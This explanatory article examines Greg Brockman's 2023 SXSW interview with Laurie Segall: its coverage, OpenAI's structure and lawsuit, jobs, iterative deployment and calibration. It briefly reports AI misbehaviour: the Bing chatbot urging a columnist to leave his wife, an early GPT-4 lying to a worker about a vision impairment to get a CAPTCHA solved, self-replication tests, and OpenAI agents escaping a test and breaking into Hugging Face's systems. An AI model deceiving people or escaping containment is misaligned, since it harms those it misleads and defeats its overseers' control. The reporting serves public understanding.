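# Greg Brockman's interview with Laurie Segall at SXSW, March 2023

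## The session, its recording and the press coverage

On the afternoon of Friday 10 March 2023, the journalist Laurie Segall interviewed Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, at South by Southwest (SXSW), an annual technology, film and music festival and conference in Austin, Texas. OpenAI had launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, a little over three months earlier, and it released GPT-4, a stronger model, four days after the interview.

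Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to help found OpenAI. According to Time, he still spent around 80% of a very long working week writing code as OpenAI's president. SXSW (2023) announced the session on 14 February and described Segall as founder and CEO of Dot Dot Dot Media.

OpenAI had started as a nonprofit research lab. By 2023 the nonprofit controlled a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed limit. Most people knew OpenAI for DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and ChatGPT, which answers almost anything a user types. ChatGPT had reached a million users within a week, according to a report by the bank UBS. Laura Lorek, the publisher of the local technology site Silicon Hills News, quoted the report in an article on the festival.

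ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Yao (2023) summarised in *The Story Behind ChatGPT* how OpenAI turns such a model into a usable chatbot. The company first trains a base model, which only predicts text and is trained on both true and false statements. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which people's judgements steer the model towards better answers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AGI did not exist in March 2023, but OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that it would benefit all of humanity, and Brockman returned to that mission on stage.

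### The date and the room

SXSW's livestream schedule (2023) listed the conversation for 2:30pm Central on Friday 10 March. The session's own page, SXSW's *OpenAI Co-founder on ChatGPT, DALL·E, and the Impact of Generative AI* (2023), shows only when the video became available on demand, 2:30pm Central on Saturday 11 March.

Two other pieces of evidence agree. Axios' *AI dominates South by Southwest* (2023) ran a Getty photograph of Segall and Brockman on stage with 10 March in the caption. And the Indian edition of Business Insider's *At SXSW, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman tried to quell misinformation fears* (2023) bears a time stamp of 6:19 in the morning on 11 March, Indian time. In Austin that was 6:49 in the evening on the 10th, a little over four hours after the session began. (Lorek is a day out on a neighbouring date, putting the release of GPT-4 on 13 March instead of the 14th.)

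The session was held at the Austin Convention Center and was full. A Daily Dot reporter found a line that ran nearly halfway around the fourth floor, made up of people who could not get a seat. MediaCat UK's *SXSW*, a trade-press recap, counted the session among the busiest of the day. Lorek and the Daily Dot called it a keynote, but SXSW billed it as a "featured session", one rank lower.

### The recordings

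SXSW keeps a video of the session on its schedule page, behind a sign-in. It also posted a video on YouTube, with Brockman's name added to the session's title, and Lorek embedded that video in the Silicon Hills News article. An audio-only podcast version came out on 18 April 2023, more than five weeks after the event.

Speech-recognition software produced the transcript from SXSW's recording. The transcript is by far the quickest record to search, but also the easiest to misread. It has no speaker labels, so readers have to work out from context whether Segall or Brockman is speaking, which is usually obvious but not always. Such software also tends to mistake a word for another that sounds like it. The transcript is good enough for the gist of an answer, but if an argument depends on one word, that word needs to be checked against the recording, or at least against an independent quotation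 of the same sentence.

People who reach the session through SXSW's retrospective pages will meet a plain mistake. In its gallery for the first day, SXSW (2023) heads Brockman's photograph "Former OpenAI Co-founder", and the same heading turns up in SXSW's *The Ultimate Gathering of Visionaries* (2023), directly above a sentence that introduces him as "President and Co-Founder of OpenAI". The sentence is right and the heading is wrong. Brockman was president at the time and was president again, or still, in 2026, as the title of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* makes clear. (It is also hard to see how anyone could become a former co-founder.)

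### What the reporters took away

The official description, which SXSW lets participants write, listed ethical guardrails, the future of identity and "what it means to be human" as topics. Reporters wrote about narrower topics, which depended largely on who their readers were.

J. Clara Chan of the Hollywood Reporter reported the same day on Brockman's remarks about entertainment. Cleo Scott drew heavily on Chan's story in *ChatGPT Co-Wrote an Episode of South Park*, an article for a University of Richmond law journal. According to Scott, Chan paired Brockman's remarks with a statement from the Writers Guild of America West, the screenwriters' union, which said it was "monitoring" ChatGPT in case its members needed more protection.

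Business Insider reported in its headline that Brockman was trying to quell worries about misinformation, but the article does not quote him on that subject. It quotes him on bias, the "higher level skills" that people will need, and the "amplification of what humans can do". His answer to the misinformation question is in the transcript.

Deborah Yao, the editor of the trade publication AI Business, took four days to produce her report, the most useful of the written ones. It is mainly a company history, covering the 2015 dinner where the founders discussed starting a lab, the realisation that no nonprofit would raise a billion dollars, and an early language model that learned on its own to distinguish favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Yao also included some of Brockman's remarks about things going wrong, including the Bing chatbot that had urged a New York Times columnist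 to leave his wife.

Lorek's article, published on 29 March, made the session the first of five takeaways from the festival, under a heading with the phrase "freakier than HAL", a reference to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Lorek wrote that Brockman "seemed a bit scared" of the technology, whereas Business Insider, which covered the same conversation, put "optimistic" in its headline. Lorek does report that Brockman voiced concern about deploying the technology in harmful ways, so the impression had some basis, but the article doesn't quote him saying he was afraid. The Daily Dot piece, written for people who make online content for a living, took a couple of lines about ChatGPT being free and simple to use, then moved on to the other panels.

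The local daily, the Austin American-Statesman, covered the session on 11 March, and an angry post about its story appeared on the forum Democratic Underground the same day under the title *Co-founder of OpenAI thinks ChatGPT is too woke* (2023). The title goes further than the published quotations, in which Brockman conceded that critics of the chatbot's slant had a point. The post also suggests a different context for another of his remarks. Scott, following Chan, quotes Brockman as saying that ChatGPT could take over jobs where people "didn't want human judgment there in the first place", in an article about screenwriters, where it sounds like a judgment on screenwriting. The poster, working from the Statesman story, took the remark to be about content moderation, which means deciding which posts a website should remove. If the poster was right, the remark had lost its original context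 within about a week.

According to a German report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had turned down an invitation to the festival. SXSW's announcement of 14 February names only Brockman from OpenAI, which neither supports the report nor rules it out.

### Two misheard words

The most important misquotation is in Business Insider, which quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI wanted a system that would "treat all mainstream sites equally". In the transcript, the word is "sides", which makes the sentence about politics, the subject of the complaints from Elon Musk and other critics. The article repeats the misreading elsewhere, twice describing the complaint against ChatGPT as bias against "certain sources of information".

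NAB Amplify, the website of an American broadcasters' association, also prints "sides", but this is weaker support than it looks. Its article repeats a whole sentence from Business Insider word for word, so it drew on that report and may simply have corrected the quotation. Axios' *Checking in with Open AI* (2023), a separate interview from the same festival, is much better evidence. Asked there about "woke AI", Brockman said OpenAI wanted a system that "isn't really on anyone's side" and that treats "all the mainstream sides equally". Evidently he was using a stock phrase with the word "sides" that month.

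Yao made a smaller error, writing in AI Business that OpenAI did extra work before the launch to make ChatGPT more "alive". The transcript has "aligned", the field's usual term for a system that behaves as people intend, and this fits far better with the testing Yao goes on to describe. A few paragraphs later, Yao has Brockman calling the new kind of internet content "alive" because people can talk to it, and the word makes sense there. But a reader who saw only the first quotation could think that OpenAI's president had claimed to be bringing a chatbot to life.

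NAB Amplify also needs careful reading because it combines Brockman's stage remarks with quotations from two other interviews, one with The Information before the festival and one with Fast Company after the session, and doesn't always show which is which. For instance, it prints "This is the pain of the learning" shortly after a quotation from the Fast Company interview, so the line seems to come from there, but Yao reports nearly the same words from the stage in Austin. Brockman also spoke to Axios, and he covered much the same ground in all four conversations, which took place within a few weeks. Any quotation from him about neutrality or guardrails that is given without a venue could come from any of them.

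### The *Game of Thrones* remark

Brockman's most widely repeated remark was about entertainment rather than bias or AGI. He had been describing ChatGPT as a set of assistants who are imperfect but "eager and never sleep", and who could take over the drudge work in writing and coding. He then said that entertainment could become more interactive. People still upset about the last season of *Game of Thrones*, the HBO fantasy series whose 2019 finale disappointed many fans, might ask an AI for a different ending and even put themselves into it as a main character. "That is what entertainment will look like," he said.

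Chan's story in the Hollywood Reporter put Brockman's remark in its headline on the day of the interview. By 15 March the fan site Winter Is Coming had tried his idea, asking the chatbot for a new final episode, which it produced as text (*ChatGPT rewrites Game of Thrones ending*, 2023). Brian Contreras was more skeptical in *Is AI where entertainment industry is headed, or is the hype undeserved?*, a Los Angeles Times story from the same month, and placed the remark among the grander promises of AI's "most eager boosters".

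On 5 May, eight weeks after the session, Jake Coyle of the Associated Press reported on the screenwriters' strike, which had begun since then. *ChatGPT is the 'terrifying' subtext of the writers' strike* (Coyle, 2023) opens with Brockman's remark about *Game of Thrones*, which Coyle uses to represent the technology industry in the labour dispute. Coyle writes only that Brockman "was recently extolling" AI, and does not mention Austin or Segall.

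The writers in Coyle's report feared that a studio would have a chatbot produce a rough first draft from a prompt such as "a heist movie set in Beijing", then hire a writer at a lower rate to punch it up. Brockman's example was about an audience member playing with a finished show, which has no bearing on what a studio pays for a draft. His comment about drudge work was much closer to the guild's concern, but hardly anyone repeated it.

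Still, Coyle had reason to connect the two. If every viewer can have a private ending, somebody has to decide who owns it and who earns from it, and Brockman addressed neither question in his example. The poster on Democratic Underground had noticed this in March and thought George R.R. Martin, who wrote the novels, should have some say.

At that point in the strike, the guild wanted more safeguards on the use of AI in screenwriting, while the studios' bargaining body offered a yearly meeting to discuss the technology. Few of the writers Coyle quoted were impressed by the chatbot's prose. Danny Strong, the creator of *Dopesick*, called the chatbot "a terrible writer" and said he was not yet terrified for that reason, though he acknowledged that this could change.

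OpenAI later built Sora, which generates video from a written description, and in February 2025 its executives went to Los Angeles to offer it to the major studios. Fortune (2025), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that they left without a deal. The studios were worried about what OpenAI would do with their data and how the unions, which had been on strike less than two years before, would react. Fortune did not list the quality of the videos among the reasons.

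So Brockman's idea reached the public without them. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* reports that when a writer for the magazine tried it, Monroe, who died in 1962, appeared as one of the show's dragon-riding Targaryens, reading a magazine in the saddle. The writer had expected Disney to offer this first, with characters it owned or had licensed. Sora 2 produced a single scene, far short of a new finale, and copyright complaints began almost immediately.

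## Human-level AI, work and control of OpenAI

Brockman traced his belief that AGI was achievable to an idea in a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The paper introduced the Turing test, which a machine passes if people talking to it can't tell it from a human. Turing also asked how to build such a machine. Writing a rule for every possible question looked hopeless, so he proposed a "child machine" that would start out knowing little and learn from a teacher's rewards and punishments.

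Brockman told the story at greater length to Stratechery in September 2026. As a programmer, he could only make a computer solve problems whose solutions he already understood. A machine that learned might solve problems that no person had solved. At Harvard he asked his professors about AI research, and they showed him language software built on parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammar. He decided this was not what Turing had meant.

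He became interested again after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. When he was about to leave Stripe in 2015, its co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Sam Altman for advice, partly hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. About three minutes into the meeting, they discovered they both wanted to do something in AI.

The founding dinner took place that year at the Rosewood, an expensive hotel in Silicon Valley. Altman and Elon Musk met there with leading AI researchers, according to Yao, to discuss a lab that would give its research away. They thought that if everyone had access, well-meaning people could build AI to offset whatever bad actors built, and the big technology companies could not keep AI to themselves.

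### Computing power and the Amazon reviews

None of this showed that AGI could be built. Brockman gave better evidence when he told the audience that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems was doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, it grows roughly elevenfold in a year (2^(12/3.5)). Doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law for computer chips, gives about 1.6-fold growth in a year (2^(12/18)). Over five years, the faster rate gives about 145,000-fold growth and the slower one about tenfold.

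Brockman's figure matches one in *AI and Compute*, an analysis that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018. It covered record-setting training runs between 2012 and 2017, so the figure was already old when he used it. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. That is still much faster than chips improve, because companies also buy more chips and run them for longer. But over five years, growth of 4.5 times a year would multiply compute by about 1,800, roughly an eightieth of what Brockman's rate would give.

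His argument still holds at the slower rate, because it requires computing power to grow quickly, not at a particular rate. It also requires the extra computing power to produce something like understanding, and he cited an experiment with Amazon reviews to support that.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the experiment in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a neural network on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict each character from the ones before it. Training took a month on four graphics processors. The training data did not mark which reviews were favourable.

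The researchers then examined the network's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers that changes as the network reads. They trained a simple classifier on those numbers, using sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative. The classifier was right on 91.8% of a standard set of sentences from film reviews, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system. One of the 4,096 numbers held most of the information about whether a text was positive or negative. That number alone gave about 92% accuracy on a different set of film reviews, almost as good as the whole list. When the researchers fixed it at a high or low value, the network wrote glowing or angry reviews.

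A likely explanation is that knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps predict what comes next. For example, some words are much more probable than others after "I returned it because". Training a network to predict text well would therefore favor keeping track of the reviewer's opinion.

Brockman told the Austin audience that this was when OpenAI knew that a language model had "transcended syntax" and moved to semantics, from the structure of sentences to their meaning. The accuracy figures alone can't support that, because in 2012 Sida Wang and Christopher Manning had reached about 91% on the same longer film reviews by counting words and pairs of words, which doesn't require understanding them. The better evidence is that the network learned to detect sentiment without labels, and that changing one number in it changed the opinion in the text it produced. Still, sentiment is a small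 part of meaning, and product reviews are about the easiest place to learn it. The result was a good reason to try a larger model, and OpenAI did. By September 2026 it was training on more than 100,000 graphics processors at once, over 25,000 times as many as Radford and colleagues had used.

### The capped-profit company

Buying processors in such numbers takes more money than charities usually raise. "We are a weird-looking company," Brockman said in Austin. He explained that OpenAI had at first planned to open-source everything, letting anyone use and alter its work for free. As a nonprofit it set out to raise $100 million, which he remembered a Silicon Valley investor calling "a staggering amount for a nonprofit", and it succeeded. (OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million, including $38 million from Musk.) But the founders concluded that they would need at least ten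 times as much, more than any nonprofit could raise.

So in 2019 they set up the capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. The founders were planning for that case because they expected AGI to create more wealth than any earlier technology.

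The other safeguard was the nonprofit's board, and Brockman said that most of its directors could not have a profit interest in the company. Under the rules OpenAI published in 2019, only those directors could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI dropped its plan to open-source everything. When it released GPT-4, four days after the interview, the technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power behind it. In August 2025, OpenAI did publish two smaller models that anyone could download. But in September 2026, Brockman would not tell Stratechery the size or design of GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship.

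The board's independence was tested eight months after the interview, when four of the six directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. The next morning, he and Altman were at Altman's house designing a backup company called "Phoenix", according to the summary of Farnam Street's podcast interview with Brockman, *Inside the 72 Hours That Almost Killed OpenAI*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to them and their colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had fired him were off the board.

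The structure had formally worked as Brockman described it. Directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and they did. But the staff, many of whom held stakes in the company, could reverse the decision by threatening to quit, and Microsoft could offer them jobs without having a seat on the board. Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came from "interpersonal tensions" that the company had failed to deal with, and that he saw no direct link to ChatGPT's success. He was on one side of the dispute, but whether or not he is right about the cause, the episode showed how little the board could do once the employees opposed it.

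OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors, so it still has the formal control Brockman described. However, the promise that it would receive wealth above a fixed limit has ended, and it now benefits from the company's success mainly as a large shareholder.

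### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose and profiting from it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company. He had paid nothing for it, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyer confronted him with a line from his private 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In Austin, Brockman had said only that a majority of the board had no profit interest. That was consistent with his holding a stake, but he chaired the board and was in the minority that did have a profit interest.

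The testimony also supported part of his account. By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit arm to pay for the work, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a report by NPR. They fell out over who would control it, an uncomfortable question for a group formed partly out of fear that one person might control advanced AI. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

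On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk had sought up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of OpenAI Group PBC, the new name that SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) uses for the company.

The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations, according to the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless presented the verdict as proof that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk announced an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested it would be difficult, because the date the time limit expired is a question of fact and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. OpenAI's new structure remained in place, but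 the court had not ruled on whether the founders had broken their duty to the charity.

### What would happen to jobs

Brockman expected AI to take over cognitive tasks before physical ones. He told Segall that it had not yet automated any whole job, and he named content moderators as the workers most exposed. The moderator example supports the Democratic Underground poster, who thought his remark about jobs that never needed human judgment was about moderation.

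Content moderation was a reasonable pick. Moderators apply a written policy to one post after another, and a language model can read both the policy and the post. OpenAI began promoting GPT-4 for this work in August 2023. In October 2024 TikTok cut about 500 jobs in Malaysia, many of them in moderation, as it moved more of the work to AI.

The best measure of his wider forecast is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, about a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is very fast progress on work done at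 a computer, as Brockman predicted, but the best agent still falls short on most of the projects. A freelance project is also easier to hand over than a job, which usually includes deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for it afterwards.

Employment figures have moved much less, and studies from 2026 disagree about why. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada saw little evidence that AI was responsible, since hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. If AI caused the American and French declines, employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners while keeping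 their existing staff. That fits Brockman's claim that AI takes over tasks before it takes over jobs.

His forecast for his own profession has held up best. In Austin he said that programmers would become managers of software that writes and tests code. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that new models released around December 2025 had raised AI's share of a person's tasks from about 20% to about 80%. As evidence he cited a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to code. For much of 2025 an AI needed about four hours and several prompts to reproduce it, but in December it needed one prompt. These are his impressions of his own company's products, and the percentages aren't measurements. But when he was asked on the Farnam Street podcast how much of OpenAI's code AI now writes, he answered that "it's hard to know what percent is not".

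Brockman's stories from 2026 also show what this kind of management involves. A month before a deadline on OpenAI's own chip, engineers had to choose between understanding the improvements an AI had made to the design and getting more of them. They chose to get more, and studied the changes afterwards. Brockman defended this to Stratechery by saying that the team could automatically check that the design was correct. Most office work can't be checked this way. Brockman insisted to Kantrowitz that people remain accountable for what their agents do, but a manager who can't follow the work may be accountable only in that they get the blame.

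### When AGI arrives and who governs it

Brockman also told Kantrowitz earlier in 2026 that he was "basically like 70-80% there" on AGI, and that he expected it within a couple of years. By AGI he meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, but would still be "jagged", far better than people at some things and oddly bad at others.

By September he had gone further. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was vaguer in a Stratechery interview recorded before the announcement, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

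Using the term AGI had also become much less financially risky. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, the nonprofit's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Declaring it in 2023 could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the launch briefing in which Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept"; Siegler calls it a marketing term.

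OpenAI's charter defines AGI in less spiritual terms, by its performance on "most economically valuable work". On the Remote Labor Index, Astra matched or beat the professional on about 21% of projects. Freelance projects are only part of the economy, so the score can't settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition, but it is hard to reconcile with "most". On the other hand, Astra helped to improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers, which very few people could do. Brockman has the stronger argument if AGI means a machine that can do remarkable intellectual work across many fields, but OpenAI had not achieved AGI by the charter's definition.

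His emphasis has shifted on who should govern such systems. Ten weeks after the Austin interview, he was talking about "super intelligence", meaning AI well beyond human level, and calling for countries to cooperate on it, according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023). In the same month, he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect the most powerful AI projects and could limit how companies deployed them, but would leave smaller projects alone.

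In 2026 he talked to Kantrowitz mostly about "resilience". He rejected the idea that AI would be safest with a single developer, who would face no competition and could take time to get it right. He preferred many developers, with society building protections around AI as it had around electricity, such as safety standards, inspectors and regulators. The two positions are compatible, since an international inspectorate could be one of those protections. But the comparison with electricity is weak because a badly wired house mostly endangers the people in it and next door. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

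Brockman also told Stratechery that it was very important not to lock up AI's abilities in a few labs forever. At first, though, OpenAI released its Astra model only to a limited set of organisations, Fried reported, and kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

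## Releasing systems early to find their faults

Brockman also thought that spreading AI widely made it safer. OpenAI practises iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems to the public and using what goes wrong to correct them and the next ones. In Austin, he began his case for it by claiming that the public underestimates what language models can do, which he considered dangerous. He added that weak systems do little harm when they fail, whereas a later one might be good at persuading people, so he wanted to find the faults before then.

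Brockman told Axios the same month that the alternative to early release is for a lab to develop its technology "without any contact with reality", then deploy it and hope that the safety work was right. As part of its plan to release early, OpenAI also cut its prices by about 70% in 2022 and roughly tenfold in 2023, partly because it needed feedback.

Brockman gave the Austin audience a rule of thumb: if a release shows no failures, the company held it back too long. He added that the rule does not always hold. It makes sense where a failure does less harm than the delay needed to prevent it, and where the company can undo the damage. A wrong answer about a film usually meets both conditions, unlike a failure in an aircraft. Most of the disagreement about iterative deployment is over whether a chatbot is more like the film example or the aircraft, and the answer can change as the models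 improve and more people use them.

### ChatGPT's launch

In June 2020, OpenAI opened an API that let other companies' software send text to its models and get replies. By the time it launched ChatGPT, it had spent almost two and a half years watching how outsiders used the models, and the abuse it found was often a kind it hadn't prepared for.

Brockman said the company then spent months on beta testing and red teaming, which means paying people to try to make a system misbehave before others do. He told staff they must not end up switching ChatGPT off within three days. Yao reports that they wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages.

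In 2026, Brockman told Stratechery more about the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use it, so it did not look likely to be popular. Staff already had GPT-4, which had finished training in about August 2022, and by comparison they saw little but flaws in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They launched ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", largely to get the servers and software ready for GPT-4. After the launch, every system that could break did, including the login page. OpenAI had made the same mistake that Brockman attributed to the public, which is decent evidence for the first step of his argument.

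Testing can't replace release because a small group of testers will probably miss rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one user in 100,000. The chance that it would turn up among 200 testers is about 0.2%, but it would affect about ten of ChatGPT's first million users and 10,000 of the billion people who use it now. So Brockman was right that releases reveal faults that testers miss. But his argument was mostly about the strength of the model, and the harm done in finding faults this way also depends on the size of the audience.

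By March 2023 OpenAI had released four or five versions of ChatGPT. Brockman said that the later versions were more factual and that old jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, no longer worked.

### Sydney and GPT-4

The best-known failure that winter came in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

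Brockman replied in Austin that Sydney had been unconvincing and had done no harm. Roose stayed with his wife, though he wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so much that he had trouble sleeping. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges because long ones seemed to trigger the behaviour. This seemed to be the kind of failure Brockman wanted, because everyone could see it and Microsoft could contain it within days.

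Brockman refused to discuss GPT-4 on stage, but assured the audience that OpenAI released a system only when it was satisfied with the system's safety. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days later, on 14 March. GeekWire reported that day that Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi had said users of the Bing preview, launched on 7 February, had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model" over the previous five weeks. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) quotes Microsoft as saying that it had customised the model for search. Sydney had therefore been running on an early version of GPT-4, so Brockman had discussed the model on stage without the audience knowing it.

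OpenAI did test GPT-4 before releasing it. Brockman said six months passed between finishing the model and launching it. The system card, a safety document that OpenAI published with the model, describes how more than 50 outside experts probed early versions for dangers. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective at this in preliminary trials. But in one exercise, an early version persuaded a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

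Brockman's assurance may have been true, since OpenAI could have been satisfied with the Bing version, or he could have meant only OpenAI's own releases. But Bing's users had been talking to GPT-4 for five weeks before they could learn which model it was or read what the testers had found. If the danger is that people don't know what the systems can do, releasing one without naming it does little to reduce that danger.

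### What post-training does to confidence

Brockman told the audience that OpenAI trains its models in two stages. He said that the base model, which comes out of the first stage, is well calibrated, and that the second stage, known as post-training, destroys the calibration.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer as its confidence. A base model would be perfectly calibrated if, for example, it got 90 of 100 questions right when it assigned its answers a probability of 90%, and 60 of another 100 right when it assigned 60%.

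Now suppose that post-training doesn't change the answers, so 150 of the 200 are still right, but raises the confidence to 95% on every question. The model's confidence is now 20 percentage points above its accuracy of 75%, and a user can no longer use it to tell which answers to check. Researchers usually measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In this example the error rises from 0 to 0.20.

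According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on part of a standard multiple-choice exam called MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. This roughly tenfold increase supports Brockman's claim that calibration got worse, but a model that is off by about seven percentage points on average has not lost its calibration altogether. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time.

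The first stage of training pushes base models towards calibration because it penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that came next. If a model gives 90% to things that happen 70% of the time, it can reduce the penalty by lowering its probabilities. Post-training often rewards the answers people prefer, without anything to keep the probabilities accurate.

Later experiments suggest that the preference step causes most of the loss of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same small model. The base version and one trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a third, which had also been trained on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly worse calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in another model and showed that reinforcement learning also degraded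 calibration.

Brockman's claim was a fair description of GPT-4, but post-training doesn't harm calibration in every model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved calibration in the Qwen3 family at every size tested. The harm also seems to be partly reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced the calibration error of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, from about 21% to 7% by using a much smaller base model to correct its confidence.

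Good calibration would not stop a model from making things up, either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model cannot work out a birthday from a pattern, so it depends on having seen the date often enough. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

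Post-training could teach a model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that is 60% sure, for example, expects 0.6 points from guessing and none from abstaining.

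"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. (The paper prints two, which doesn't fit its formula.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by guessing, so it should abstain. At 90% it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

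This is awkward for iterative deployment. Users noticed ChatGPT inventing facts almost as soon as it came out. Nearly three years later, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, found that the latest models still did it. OpenAI knew about the fault early, as Brockman wanted, but the tests the field uses to measure progress were rewarding it.

### The pause letter and the race

Learning from a release also takes time, and competition reduces the time available. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive before developing it. Brockman's approach relies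 on releasing a system to discover many of those effects.

At the festival, before the letter came out, he told Axios that "a race to the top on safety is wonderful" and that he thought this was the likely net effect of the big technology companies' rush into AI. He also warned that races can have bad side effects.

For the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI released the model on 14 March anyway, with a livestreamed demonstration by Brockman.

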